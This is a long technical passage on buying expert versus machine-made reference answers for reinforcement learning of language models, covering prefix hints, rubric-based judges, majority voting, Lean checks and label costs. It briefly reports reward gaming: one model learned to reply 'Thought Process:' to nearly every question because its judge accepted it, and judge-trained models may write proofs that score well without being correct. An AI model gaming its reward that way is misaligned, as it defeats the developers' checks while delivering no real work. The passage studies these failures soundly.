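Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) take all their prefixes from models in *Reuse your FLOPs*. Their method, PrefixRL, starts with 1,000 problems that a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had not solved in 512 attempts. The team kept sampling attempts at each problem until the model produced a correct one, cut that attempt at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 original problems.

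With PrefixRL, Llama's one-attempt score rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on the 2025 AIME and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT. The strongest alternative was to train the model to imitate the correct attempts and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training score with half as much computation, including the computation used to find the correct attempts. Prefixes written by Qwen3-4B worked about as well for Llama as prefixes Llama wrote itself.

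Performance on the bare questions improved even when the team trained the model only on prefixed ones, which the paper calls "back-generalization". With very long prefixes, this improvement took many more training steps. On one problem, the model also moved away from a method found in many of the prefixes. At first, nearly 90% of its answers to the prefixed version mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, because many of the prefixes did. During training, the theorem became rarer and another approach, which had appeared in under 2% of answers, became common. Answers to the bare question changed in the same way. Setlur and colleagues conclude that the model uses much of the same internal machinery for both versions, so the transfer involves more than learning to reach the end of the prefix.

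In another test, the team put a different problem and its full solution in front of the question. When two problems could be solved with the same strategy, training on the first with the second and its solution shown brought the success rate in four attempts to 63% on the first and 60% on the second, which the model was not being asked to solve. Training on the first problem alone brought the rate on that problem to only 18%. Showing an unrelated problem gave no such benefit. The test used only three problems, but its result contrasts with the finding by Ichihara and colleagues that mismatched solutions did no harm. An expert solution may help with related questions, provided they need the same idea.

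PrefixRL weakens the case for buying human solutions to questions that a model can solve, but only rarely. If an expert solution costs $1,000 and an attempt by a small model costs half a cent, the expert is cheaper only when the model succeeds less than once in 200,000 attempts. A stronger model, if the developer has access to one, could lower the cost further.

But the calculation assumes that a correct final answer comes from correct reasoning, which becomes less likely as successes become rarer. In the counting question about $x^2 + 2y^2 = z^2$, a model that guessed a whole number from 0 to 99 at random would get the answer, 36, about once in 100 attempts. If it found a real derivation only once in 10,000 attempts, nearly all its correct answers would be guesses, and the prefixes taken from them would be useless. A team can reduce this risk by writing questions whose answers are hard to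 guess and by having someone read the rare successes before cutting them into prefixes.

Human solutions are still needed when no available model can solve the question legitimately at a reasonable cost. They are also safer for proofs, which have no final answer to check against. Qu and colleagues add that a model may lack the knowledge to use even a good prefix. In that case, the team would have to turn the solution into something the model can learn from directly, as DAIL tries to do.

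### Correcting for the hint

Part of the training in POPE and PrefixRL rewards the model for answering well with a hint, but users will want good answers without one. These goals can conflict because a model could learn to write "continuing from the given substitution" and finish correctly, which is useless when it hasn't been given a substitution.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, first measured how strongly hints affect success. On hard problems from the MATH collection, the average reward rose from 0.091 when the model saw none of the reference solution to 0.790 when it saw all of it, so it still failed about a fifth of the time with the full solution. The 0.091 figure must come from a looser selection than the 595 problems later used for training, because the model had failed those 595 in all of 64 attempts and scored only 0.7% on them before training.

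Their method keeps the hinted attempts but changes how much credit each token receives. If $x$ is the question, $h$ the hint and $y_t$ the token at position $t$, the program multiplies the advantage by

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model being trained would write the token without the hint, and the denominator is the probability that the model gave it with the hint when it made the attempt. If a hint about elliptic curves raises the probability of the word "elliptic" from 3% to 60%, the ratio is 0.05, and the word gets a twentieth of the credit. A routine step of algebra that is equally likely with or without the hint has a ratio of 1 and gets full credit. GRPO also limits how far a ratio above 1 can increase the credit for a success, which prevents very large updates.

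If the model solves the question with probability $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it, then for whole attempts, successes keep an average of $p/q$ of their credit, and failures count an average of $(1-p)/(1-q)$ times as much. With $p$ at 1% and $q$ at 50%, successes keep 2% of their credit and failures count almost double. This is because a success that depended on the hint is weak evidence of what the model can do alone, while a failure despite the hint is a bad sign.

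Taken literally, this correction would bring back the original difficulty. If the model had no chance without the hint, $p$ would be zero and the successes would get no credit. The method avoids this in practice by applying the ratio to one token at a time. If ten tokens in an attempt each have a ratio of 0.05, the ratio for the whole attempt is at most about one in ten trillion unless other tokens offset it, but the hundreds of ordinary tokens around them still get nearly full credit. The model therefore learns the routine parts of the solution quickly and the decisive idea slowly. This is probably a fair compromise, though the method only approximates the goal the theory describes.

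The team compared the methods on three sizes of Qwen2.5, using the same set of prefixed problems for each. The scores below are averages over three tests, with one attempt per problem.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 27.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| PrefixRL | 28.4% | 23.4% | 16.4% |
| POPE | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% |
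| Off-Context GRPO | 31.7% | 25.2% | 19.4% |

Off-Context GRPO did best at every model size, but its lead over POPE is less certain than the table suggests. For the largest model, much of the lead came from one test, a set of Chinese university-entrance questions, on which both methods' scores varied by about two points between training runs. With 16 attempts, the two methods tied at 51.4%. The smaller models had only one training run each.

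Agrawal and colleagues write that methods without the correction perform worse than ordinary GRPO in smaller models. Their figures support this for PrefixRL, but POPE's one-attempt average stayed slightly above GRPO's. A team that already uses POPE has a reason to try the correction, which adds little computation, but no strong reason to expect a large gain.

Ordinary GRPO raised the score on the 595 training problems only from 0.7% to 1.0%, a much smaller gain than in the POPE experiment. Training was short, with 64 attempts per problem, so lucky successes had little time to accumulate. Under the same conditions, POPE reached 6.8% and Off-Context GRPO 6.2%. With POPE, the model still failed in more than 90% of its attempts at problems whose solutions it had partly seen.

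### Rewards for proofs and open-ended answers

For proofs and open-ended answers such as medical advice, a model judge can set the reward by applying marking criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that exact matching is a special case of this, in which the only criterion is "the final answer is correct".

Criteria can produce a training signal even when no attempt is fully correct. For example, the criteria suggested earlier for the "find all" version of the equation were a valid formula (weight 1), a proof that it is complete (weight 2), and solutions with opposite signs (weight 1). Suppose six of eight attempts give only a valid formula and earn 0.25 each, while the other two also include the solutions with opposite signs and earn 0.5 each. No attempt proves that the formula is complete, but the model can still learn because the rewards differ.

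However, the two better attempts get an advantage of 1.73, exactly what two perfect answers among six worthless ones would get, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a small improvement and a complete solution. If no attempt ever contains a proof, training will push the model towards tidy formulas that lack a proof. The expert can limit this by giving few marks for easy parts, or by capping the score of any answer that lacks the central argument.

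Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, used such marking schemes to train a 4-billion-parameter model on Olympiad proofs. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats, and caps the score at 5 out of 7 if the proof has a particular gap. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes for the roughly 5,000 problems, and a small OpenAI model applied them during training.

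The model first imitated proofs by a much larger model, DeepSeek-Math-V2, which raised its score on ProofBench from 19.5% to 33.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 44.9%. On IMO-ProofBench, imitation raised the score from 20.4% to 39.5%, and reinforcement learning added only half a point. The team removed problems on which no attempt succeeded, so the experiment does not show that partial marks can make such problems useful for training. The paper suggests using the marking scheme or a plan from a known solution as a hint, which would combine marking criteria with POPE's approach.

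A model trained against a judge may learn to write proofs that score well without being correct. An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of this, although the judge used for testing sometimes graded a little generously. The evaluator's and judge's assessments differed greatly on only one proof, a long calculation for a 2025 Olympiad problem, in which the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps. Long calculations are tedious to check, so a buyer should have an expert read some of the highest-scoring ones both during training and at the end.

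The judge can also compare a proof with an expert's worked solution. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge's instructions describe the reference solution as a standard for what is sufficient in a proof, but not as the only valid approach.

The best evidence on who should write scoring criteria comes from medicine. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with criteria written by physicians. They tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations, scoring its answers with the physicians' criteria.

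| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

For the last three rows, the judge saw all the criteria and gave one overall mark. Model-written criteria were as good as physicians' criteria when the model had a reference answer. Without one, the score was about four points lower. Most of the experts' value therefore came from the answer, which a model could turn into criteria. Scale AI sells expert work, so it had no commercial reason to prefer this result. But the study used the same small judge, GPT-4o mini, for training and for its main tests, so some of the gains may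 reflect that judge's biases.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) improved the machine-written criteria further. Their program drafts five sets, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak one's, looks for missing requirements, and removes criteria that a vague answer could satisfy. Training Qwen3.5-9B with these criteria raised its HealthBench score by 20.5% relative to its starting point and left it 4.5% ahead of a model trained with the best rival method. It kept its lead when two other judges marked the answers. The experiment did not include training on the physicians' own criteria.

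On four test sets, however, rankings of models' answers by Rubricon's criteria had an average correlation of only 0.43 with rankings by expert criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the machine's draft, which they expect to take much less time than writing from scratch. Their employer, Handshake, supplies such experts and so has an interest in this advice, but the low correlation is consistent with it.

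Expert criteria need review too. The team left out the chemistry section of one test set because its expert-written criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. It also found that the example answers people had written for HealthBench did not score highly on the physicians' criteria. This may help explain why imitating expert answers came last in the Scale AI experiment. Before training, buyers can have the judge mark the expert's own answer and, if it scores badly, find out whether the answer, the criteria or the judge is at fault.

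## Cost and quality compared with automated labelling

A model or a program can produce a reference answer for a few cents or dollars, and for most questions that answer is good enough. The five main automated sources differ most on the questions that a developer would otherwise send to experts.

| Source | How it produces a reference answer | On a question the model always gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
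| Majority vote | The model makes many attempts, and the most common answer becomes the reference | Always wrong |
| Stronger model | A better model answers the question | Right if the better model can solve it |
| Model judge | A model decides which candidate answers are correct | Has nothing right to choose, and may accept a wrong answer |
| Question template | A program calculates the answer to each version of a question | Right if the program is right, even if no model can solve the question |
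| Formal proof | A model translates the question and its answer into a formal language, and a program checks the proof | Usually gives no answer, because the model finds no proof |

### Majority vote

In *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 29,434 mathematics problems eight times each. They treated the vote on a problem as usable if at least half of the attempts agreed on an answer. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

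| Problems | No usable vote | Usable votes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 29,434 | 9% | 13% |
| 9,218 on which at most six attempts agreed | 28% | 31% |
| 20,216 on which seven or eight agreed | 0% | about 7% |

On problems where the model was unsure, the vote gave a correct reference answer only half the time. Even near-unanimous votes were wrong about 7% of the time, though some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the original answer key.

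If a model tends to make the same mistake on a question, taking a majority vote over more attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, with two possible answers, this happens whenever each attempt has less than a 50% chance of being right. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right 35% of the time with three votes, 27% with nine, and about 2% with 101.

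In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested majority voting on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, using 64 attempts by each of two small models. Compared with a single attempt, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. Even in the group of questions where the attempts agreed most, Qwen's vote was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Stronger models would do better on these questions, but they find other questions hard.

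Choosing a model's most common answer often misses a correct answer among its other attempts. When Yue and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro attempt each competition problem 64 times, its most common answer was right on 66.3% of problems, but at least one attempt was right on 85.7%.

### Stronger models and model judges

A stronger model's error rate as a labeller is the share of questions it gets wrong. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, so about 13% of its answers there would be wrong as labels. Mendes and colleagues point out that a developer whose own model is the strongest has no stronger model to use as a labeller.

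A stronger model can also check an existing answer key. For *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model trained on science and mathematics questions, the developers had GPT-OSS-120B solve each question again and kept the question if any attempt matched the key. The first attempt confirmed about 80% of the keys, and two further rounds confirmed another 8% and 4%. The remaining 8% include both questions with wrong keys and questions too hard for the checker, so this method discards some of the questions most worth keeping. Each extra attempt also adds a chance of matching a wrong key by accident.

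The cost of a usable answer rises steeply with difficulty. In *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance*, Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) asked a stronger model for solutions to 4,064 hard programming problems, with up to four attempts at each. They got 3,412 usable solutions, and none for most of the problems. Many of the problems had example tests that contradicted the question. After the team corrected the tests and restated each problem's constraints at the start, the same number of attempts produced 9,697 usable solutions. "Usable" only meant that the text was valid Python, so the number of correct solutions was probably lower.

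A model judge's errors matter more on hard questions, where fewer of the candidate answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At these error rates, about 4% of the accepted answers would be wrong if 90% of the candidates were right, and 78% would be wrong if only 10% were right.

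In practice, the judge also becomes less accurate as questions get harder. In another study in the survey, a judge with no reference answer rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of questions and 49% to the hardest quarter. Adding more judges helps less than expected because they make some of the same mistakes. One study found that nine leading models together were equivalent to about two independent votes.

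A judge can still save experts' time by removing bad candidates before a person reads them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give the number of solutions an expert must read for each valid one found:

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-T)}{p(1-F)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of candidates that are valid, $T$ the share of invalid ones the judge rejects, and $F$ the share of valid ones it wrongly rejects. If 5% of the candidates are valid and there is no judge, an expert reads 20 solutions for each valid one. On research-level mathematics, repeated votes by GPT-OSS-120B rejected 35.9% of the invalid solutions while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones, which reduces the number read from 20 to about 14. Nie and colleagues then had the model propose specific errors and check each one separately. With extra training for the checking step, the model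 rejected 62.3% of the invalid solutions, which reduces the number read to between eight and nine.

Using automated judges to reject some solutions before expert review would reduce the cost of finding one valid solution from $5,400 to about $2,300, assuming each review takes three hours at $90 an hour. The researchers deliberately used weak judges to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. They also set the rejection threshold using known answers, so a buyer would first need some expert-checked solutions of its own.

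### Answers computed from templates

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn an existing question into a template with three parts: wording with blanks, a program that picks valid values for the blanks, and a program that calculates the answer. For "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain?", the answer program subtracts the second number from the first. The team uses a template only if its answer program reproduces the known answer to the original question.

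Six specialists with PhDs solved 209 new versions of competition problems and found no errors, which puts the error rate below about 1.4% with 95% confidence. GPT-5 wrote the templates that generate new versions. The templates cost about $100 for all 1,319 school problems from GSM8K and $11 for each AIME problem. Once a template is written, each further version is almost free.

The method also works for questions that models get wrong, because the model only has to write the program. For example, a program can count the triples that satisfy $x^2 + 2y^2 = z^2$ by trying every value. It finds 36 for $z$ up to 10, which matches the expert's answer, and can then find 84 for $z$ up to 20. A program based on the incomplete printed formula would find only 18 for $z$ up to 10 and fail the check. But if the expert had recorded 18 as the answer, the faulty program would have passed, and every new version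 made from the template would have had a wrong answer.

Changing the calculation to make a harder question is riskier, since there is no known answer to check against. Specialists accepted 75.4% of these harder questions at first and 95.1% after repairs. Some programs mishandled boundary cases, and some questions could be read in two ways, but the program calculated the answer for only one. The method also works only when a program can calculate the answer, which rules out most proofs. GPT-5 could not produce a working template in 20 tries for 11 of 100 harder competition problems.

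### What a formal proof guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its stated assumptions, but Lean cannot check whether this statement means the same as the original question.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. One translation into Lean leaves out the condition that the set isn't empty. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, but it is false because a function on an empty set has no maximum, so even a capable model would fail to prove it. Other mistranslations make a problem too easy. If a translation requires a number to be both even and odd, a model can prove any claim about that number.

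Such mistranslations were common until recently. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested translations of 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A system built on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of them, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that 23.8% of all the statements were mistranslated, which accounted for most of the difference.

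The newest models do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 well-formed translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and found only four mistranslations, though some of the translations were Claude Opus 5.5's own. In audits of older systems, people disagreed with about 4% of the translations that both judges had accepted, so a few errors probably remain among the accepted translations here. Textbook statements are also easier to translate than a specialist's new question.

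Translating a proof into Lean can also hide a mistake in the original argument. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, experts found unfaithful translations of 18 out of 1,038 correct steps and 22 out of 117 incorrect ones. A student might forget to transpose a matrix, for example, and the translator would fix the error because Lean would otherwise reject the step. A team that uses Lean to check an expert's worked solution could therefore get a valid proof even though the solution is faulty.

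Software can find some bad formal statements, such as those with a simple counterexample, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that finding many other defects still requires someone to understand what the statement means. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a program translated answers into Lean and tried to prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, but it was still a useful filter. When it was applied to majority-vote answers, one model's average score after training was 35.40, compared with 35.56 after training on the true answers.

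### How many wrong answers training tolerates

Experiments on wrong labels in reinforcement learning have produced very different results, partly because they tested different kinds of error. A 2025 experiment rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random and still raised its score on a set of MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. But the gains were small or absent in other model families, and they largely disappeared on newer problems. The model may have memorized the test problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain memorization explains.

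Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training on programming problems can tolerate many wrong test results. They trained Qwen3-8B on groups of attempts at the same problem and reversed all the test results in a group with a fixed probability. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. Because they used only 90 test problems and a few training runs, the true loss at 20% could be close to three points.

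There is a simple reason why this kind of error does little harm. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so if it happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At a 20% error rate, training still pushes in the right direction with 60% of its usual strength. The errors also change each time a question comes up, so no single mistake is reinforced throughout training, whereas a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time.

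Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested how wrong answer keys affect training. They found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in a set from earlier research were either right or not reliably wrong. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different shares of wrong answers. The model's average score on mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong answers than with a clean set, and 9.8 points lower with 100% wrong answers. None of five modified training methods made up the difference.

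The wrong answers in this experiment came from the same model before training, so it could easily produce them again. It earned far more reward from the wrong answer keys than from the correct ones, and it learned to write shorter answers. Human errors also hurt performance. In a set of 600 database questions with answers written by people, Zhu and Kang corrected 372, and models trained on the original set scored 6 to 12 points lower than those trained on the corrected set.

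In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label "active" if the model sometimes gives that answer and "inactive" if it never does. An inactive label only wastes a question, but with 800 training problems, the average score fell from 44.5% when a tenth of the labels were inactive errors to 36.1% when half were.

The team then replaced a label with the model's majority answer if that answer was stable and becoming more common during training. With half the labels wrong, this brought the score back to 44.9%. But the method works only if the model can sometimes reach the right answer, so it can't repair the label on a question the model always gets wrong.

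Two sets of labels with the same error rate can therefore do different amounts of harm. When a majority vote is wrong, training always rewards a wrong answer, because the label is the answer the model gives most often. The reward makes that answer more common, which strengthens the next vote, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. An expert's wrong answer is more likely to be one the model never gives, so training never rewards it, though experts and models can both make tempting errors, such as answering 18 to the counting question.

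Training on majority votes can still work for a while. At the start of one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, only 37% of the votes were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct because most wrong attempts did not match the wrong vote and so earned nothing. In a longer run elsewhere, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the model's measured reward kept rising. To notice such a decline, a team needs some questions with trusted answers.

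Model judges need to be fairly accurate. In another study in the survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Even an accurate judge isn't enough if the model can find a response that the judge always accepts. One model learned to answer almost every question with "Thought Process:" because its judge accepted it.

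### What an expert answer costs

The basic cost of an accepted expert answer is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{writing hours} \times \text{rate} + \text{review hours} \times \text{rate}}{\text{acceptance rate}}$$

If an answer takes four hours to write and three to review, experts earn $90 an hour, and reviewers accept 70% of answers, each accepted answer costs (4 × $90 + 3 × $90)/0.7, or $900. These inputs are assumptions, although the hourly rate is close to Mercor's reported average.

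| Assumptions | Cost of an accepted answer |
|---|---|
| As above | $900 |
| 90% accepted | $700 |
| 50% accepted | $1,260 |
| Eight hours of writing | $1,410 |
| $150 an hour | $1,500 |
| Eight hours of writing, $150 an hour and 50% accepted | $3,300 |

The formula assumes the buyer pays for rejected work too. It leaves out the vendor's fee and the cost of finding good experts. If testing candidates costs $4,300 for each strong solver, and that person writes 50 accepted answers, recruitment adds $86 to the cost of each answer.

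The most obvious published figure for comparison comes from Mendes and colleagues, who write that expert solutions could cost "upwards of $1,000 per sample". They cite Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, which doesn't contain that figure. The article reports that mathematicians were offered $7,500 for each research-level problem they devised that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Devising such a problem is harder than answering a question someone else has chosen.

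The $1,000 figure is therefore a loose estimate, and its closeness to $900 doesn't confirm either number. The formula gives a cost near the $7,500 reward only with much more demanding assumptions. With 16 hours of writing, eight hours of review, a rate of $150 an hour and half the problems accepted, the cost is $7,200.

### Dividing 10,000 questions between machines and experts

Suppose a team needs reference answers for 10,000 questions. Machines label the 8,500 easier ones for $3 each and get 2% of them wrong, while experts answer the other 1,500 for $900 each. These figures are also assumptions.

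| | Machines and experts | Experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels | 8,500 × $3 = $25,500 | – |
| Expert answers | 1,500 × $900 = $1,350,000 | 10,000 × $900 = $9,000,000 |
| Total | $1,375,500 | $9,000,000 |
| Wrong machine labels | 170 | 0 |

Using only experts costs $7.6 million more and avoids at most 170 wrong labels, or nearly $45,000 per label avoided. If the loss that Zhu and Kang measured is proportional to the number of wrong labels, the loss from 170 of them in a training set of 10,000 would be about a quarter of a point, which few developers would pay $7.6 million to avoid.

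The price of machine labels hardly matters. At $30 each instead of $3, the total would rise only to about $1.6 million. The error rates matter much more. If $c_e$ and $c_m$ are the costs of an expert answer and a machine label, and $w_e$ and $w_m$ are the shares of each that are wrong, the cost of avoiding one wrong label is

$$\frac{c_e - c_m}{w_m - w_e}$$

| Machine labels that are wrong | Cost per error avoided if experts are always right | If 5% of expert answers are wrong |
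|---|---|---|
| 2% | $44,850 | Experts add errors |
| 10% | $8,970 | $17,940 |
| 31% | $2,890 | $3,450 |
| 50% | $1,790 | $1,990 |
| 100% | $897 | $944 |

The bottom row describes a majority vote on questions the model always gets wrong. For these questions, an expert is worth paying if a correct label is worth at least about $900 more to the project than a wrong one. In the top row, an expert who makes more mistakes than the machine isn't worth paying at any price. A 5% error rate is realistic for hard questions, even after a second expert has agreed with the answer.

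The saving therefore depends on sending experts the right questions. Suppose machines would give a wrong label or none for half of the 1,500 hard questions, as Qwen3-4B's votes did on problems where it was uncertain. Experts who answered all 1,500 correctly would fix 750 labels, at $1,800 each. If the team instead picked 1,500 questions at random from the 10,000, experts would fix only about 138 for the same money, or nearly $10,000 each. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from training on majority votes, where buying trusted labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse if the team chose the problems carefully, but not at random.

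Each expert correction costs more as models improve. If a new model gets only 10% of the 1,500 hard questions wrong, the cost of using experts rises from $1,800 per corrected label, which was good value, to about $9,000. The team should then label most of those questions automatically and keep experts for the ones on which strong models still disagree or fail.

A developer can also train without a reference answer for the hard question. Chen and colleagues had a model write easier questions related to each problem it was unsure about, and keep those it answered consistently. For example, for a problem about the sum of the fifth powers of three cosines, the model wrote questions about the sum of the cosines and the sum of their squares. A frozen copy of the model then received the solutions to these easier questions and guided training on the original problem. With its reasoning mode switched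 off, Qwen3-8B gained 22.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 points in an earlier experiment in which the frozen copy received the correct solution to each problem.

That comparison favours the new method, because the earlier experiment cut off the model's attempts at a quarter of the length. When the team used identical settings on Google's Gemma 4, the two methods performed about equally. There is still a strong reason to try the new method first, because it matches the results of training on correct solutions without the expense of buying them. It is less likely to help on questions that need an idea the model doesn't have.

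Test questions justify a higher price than training questions. A 500-question test would cost $450,000 at $900 per question. If 2% of its reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every question correctly will score about 98%, an error large enough to hide the difference between two leading models. Extra training data can partly make up for wrong labels, but adding test questions does not reduce this error if the same share of answers is wrong.

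Whatever the split, the team has to check the assumed 2% error rate. Experts could solve a random sample of 300 machine-labelled questions without seeing the labels. At four hours per question and $90 an hour, this would cost $108,000, though the actual cost would probably be lower because these are the easier questions. At a 2% error rate, they should find about six wrong labels. If they find 30, the error rate is about 10%, and the 8,500 machine labels contain about 850 errors instead of 170.

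## What experts can add when the model is the stronger solver

On questions with a definite answer, the best models of late 2026 are at least as reliable as most of the specialists who write the questions. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, so the score matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems.

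*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in theoretical physics. Specialists contributed 50 unpublished calculations, often by changing a problem they had solved in a recent paper. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and the ability to run code, and 46 without web search. The run with web search cost $116 in total, or $2.33 per problem, while eight hours of an expert's time at $90 an hour would cost $720.

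The one problem the model missed gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. The problem's author had started from the equation and so had information the solver lacked. The intended answer also relied on a play on the wording. None of the five AI systems in the test solved the problem.

### How the physicists settled the disputes

Chandra and colleagues initially marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several more problems. When they reviewed these problems with the experts who had contributed them, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The experts corrected their work, which showed that the model's answer had been right in every case.

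The team had asked for numerical answers, so a corrected calculation could be compared directly with the model's answer. But the experts were correcting their own mistakes and had probably seen the model's answer, so the check was not blind. It would also have missed any error that the expert and the model shared. Shared errors were more likely because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems.

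After the final runs, an automated analysis found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions. The team accepted every convention the models had used.

### What this does to the search for failures

When a model was right half the time, a disagreement with an expert usually meant that the model was wrong. Suppose the model is right with probability $m$ and the expert with probability $e$, independently, and that they never give the same wrong answer. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

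$$\frac{m(1-e)}{1-me}$$

The table assumes an expert who is right 90% of the time.

| Model's accuracy | Model right in a disagreement | Expert right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 90% | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| 98% | 83% | 15% | 2% |

If a model answers 98% of questions correctly, a team that automatically sides with the expert will usually be wrong when the two disagree. The team should check both answers instead.

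Real failures also become expensive to find. If each new question takes an expert a day, at $720, and the model solves half of them, the team pays $1,440 for each real failure. If the model solves 98%, the team pays $36,000, not counting the cost of checking the answer. The model would fail more often on questions written to defeat it. Chandra and colleagues suggest that more problems like the one about the curve would have this effect. Such problems are hard partly because the author withholds something, so a buyer should ask what a model would learn from solving them.

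Developers of weaker models can still find failures easily. In the same test, the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21 of the 50 problems. But GPT-6 Astra solved every problem they missed except the one about the curve, and for the problems it solved, an expert's answer would cost about 300 times as much as Astra's.

### The expert as checker

Even when models are the better solvers, experts may still be useful for checking what models produce. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research reports that models had written after searching the literature. The team recruited specialists who had each published a first-author paper in the area and asked them to judge whether the evidence supported individual claims. The team also hid 143 claims among the others for which it already knew the answer. On their own, the specialists judged 60.8%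 of these correctly.

The specialists then audited the verdicts of three AI agents, each more capable than the last. When an agent's verdict differed from the current one, the agent had to supply evidence, and the specialist changed the verdict only if the agent had the better case. After three rounds, 90.9% of the verdicts on the hidden claims were correct.

| Correct verdicts | All 143 claims | The 63 claims that only one of them got right |
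|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 87 | 23 |
| Agent alone | 104 | 40 |
| Expert after seeing the agent's case | 115 | 51 |

The experts were selective about when to defer to the agent. They switched to the agent's verdict on 32 of the 40 claims where only the agent was right, and kept their own on 19 of the 23 where only they were right. They had reached their own verdicts before seeing the agent's, as a blind second solver does. However, the expert and the agent were both wrong on another 16 claims, and the audit corrected none of them.

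The 60.8% figure probably understates the experts' ability. The team had planted errors in 120 of the 143 hidden claims, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The test mostly measured whether experts noticed planted errors, whereas only 27% of the ordinary claims in the test set were unsupported. Some of the later improvement may also have come from the experts looking at the same claims again.

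Auditing saved time. The original judgements took 65.5% of the experts' hours, and the three audits together took the other 34.5%. In the first audit, experts spent a little over half as long on each claim as they had on the original judgement.

A proof takes much longer to check than a single claim. Marking the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify*, which contain 1,860 steps, took 500 hours, including three rounds of review. That is at least two and a half hours per solution, or about $225 at $90 an hour, even though the markers had official solutions to refer to. They caught, for example, a general claim that the model had proved at only one point, and a proof by cases that missed a case. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open-weight model, approved both steps.

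### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

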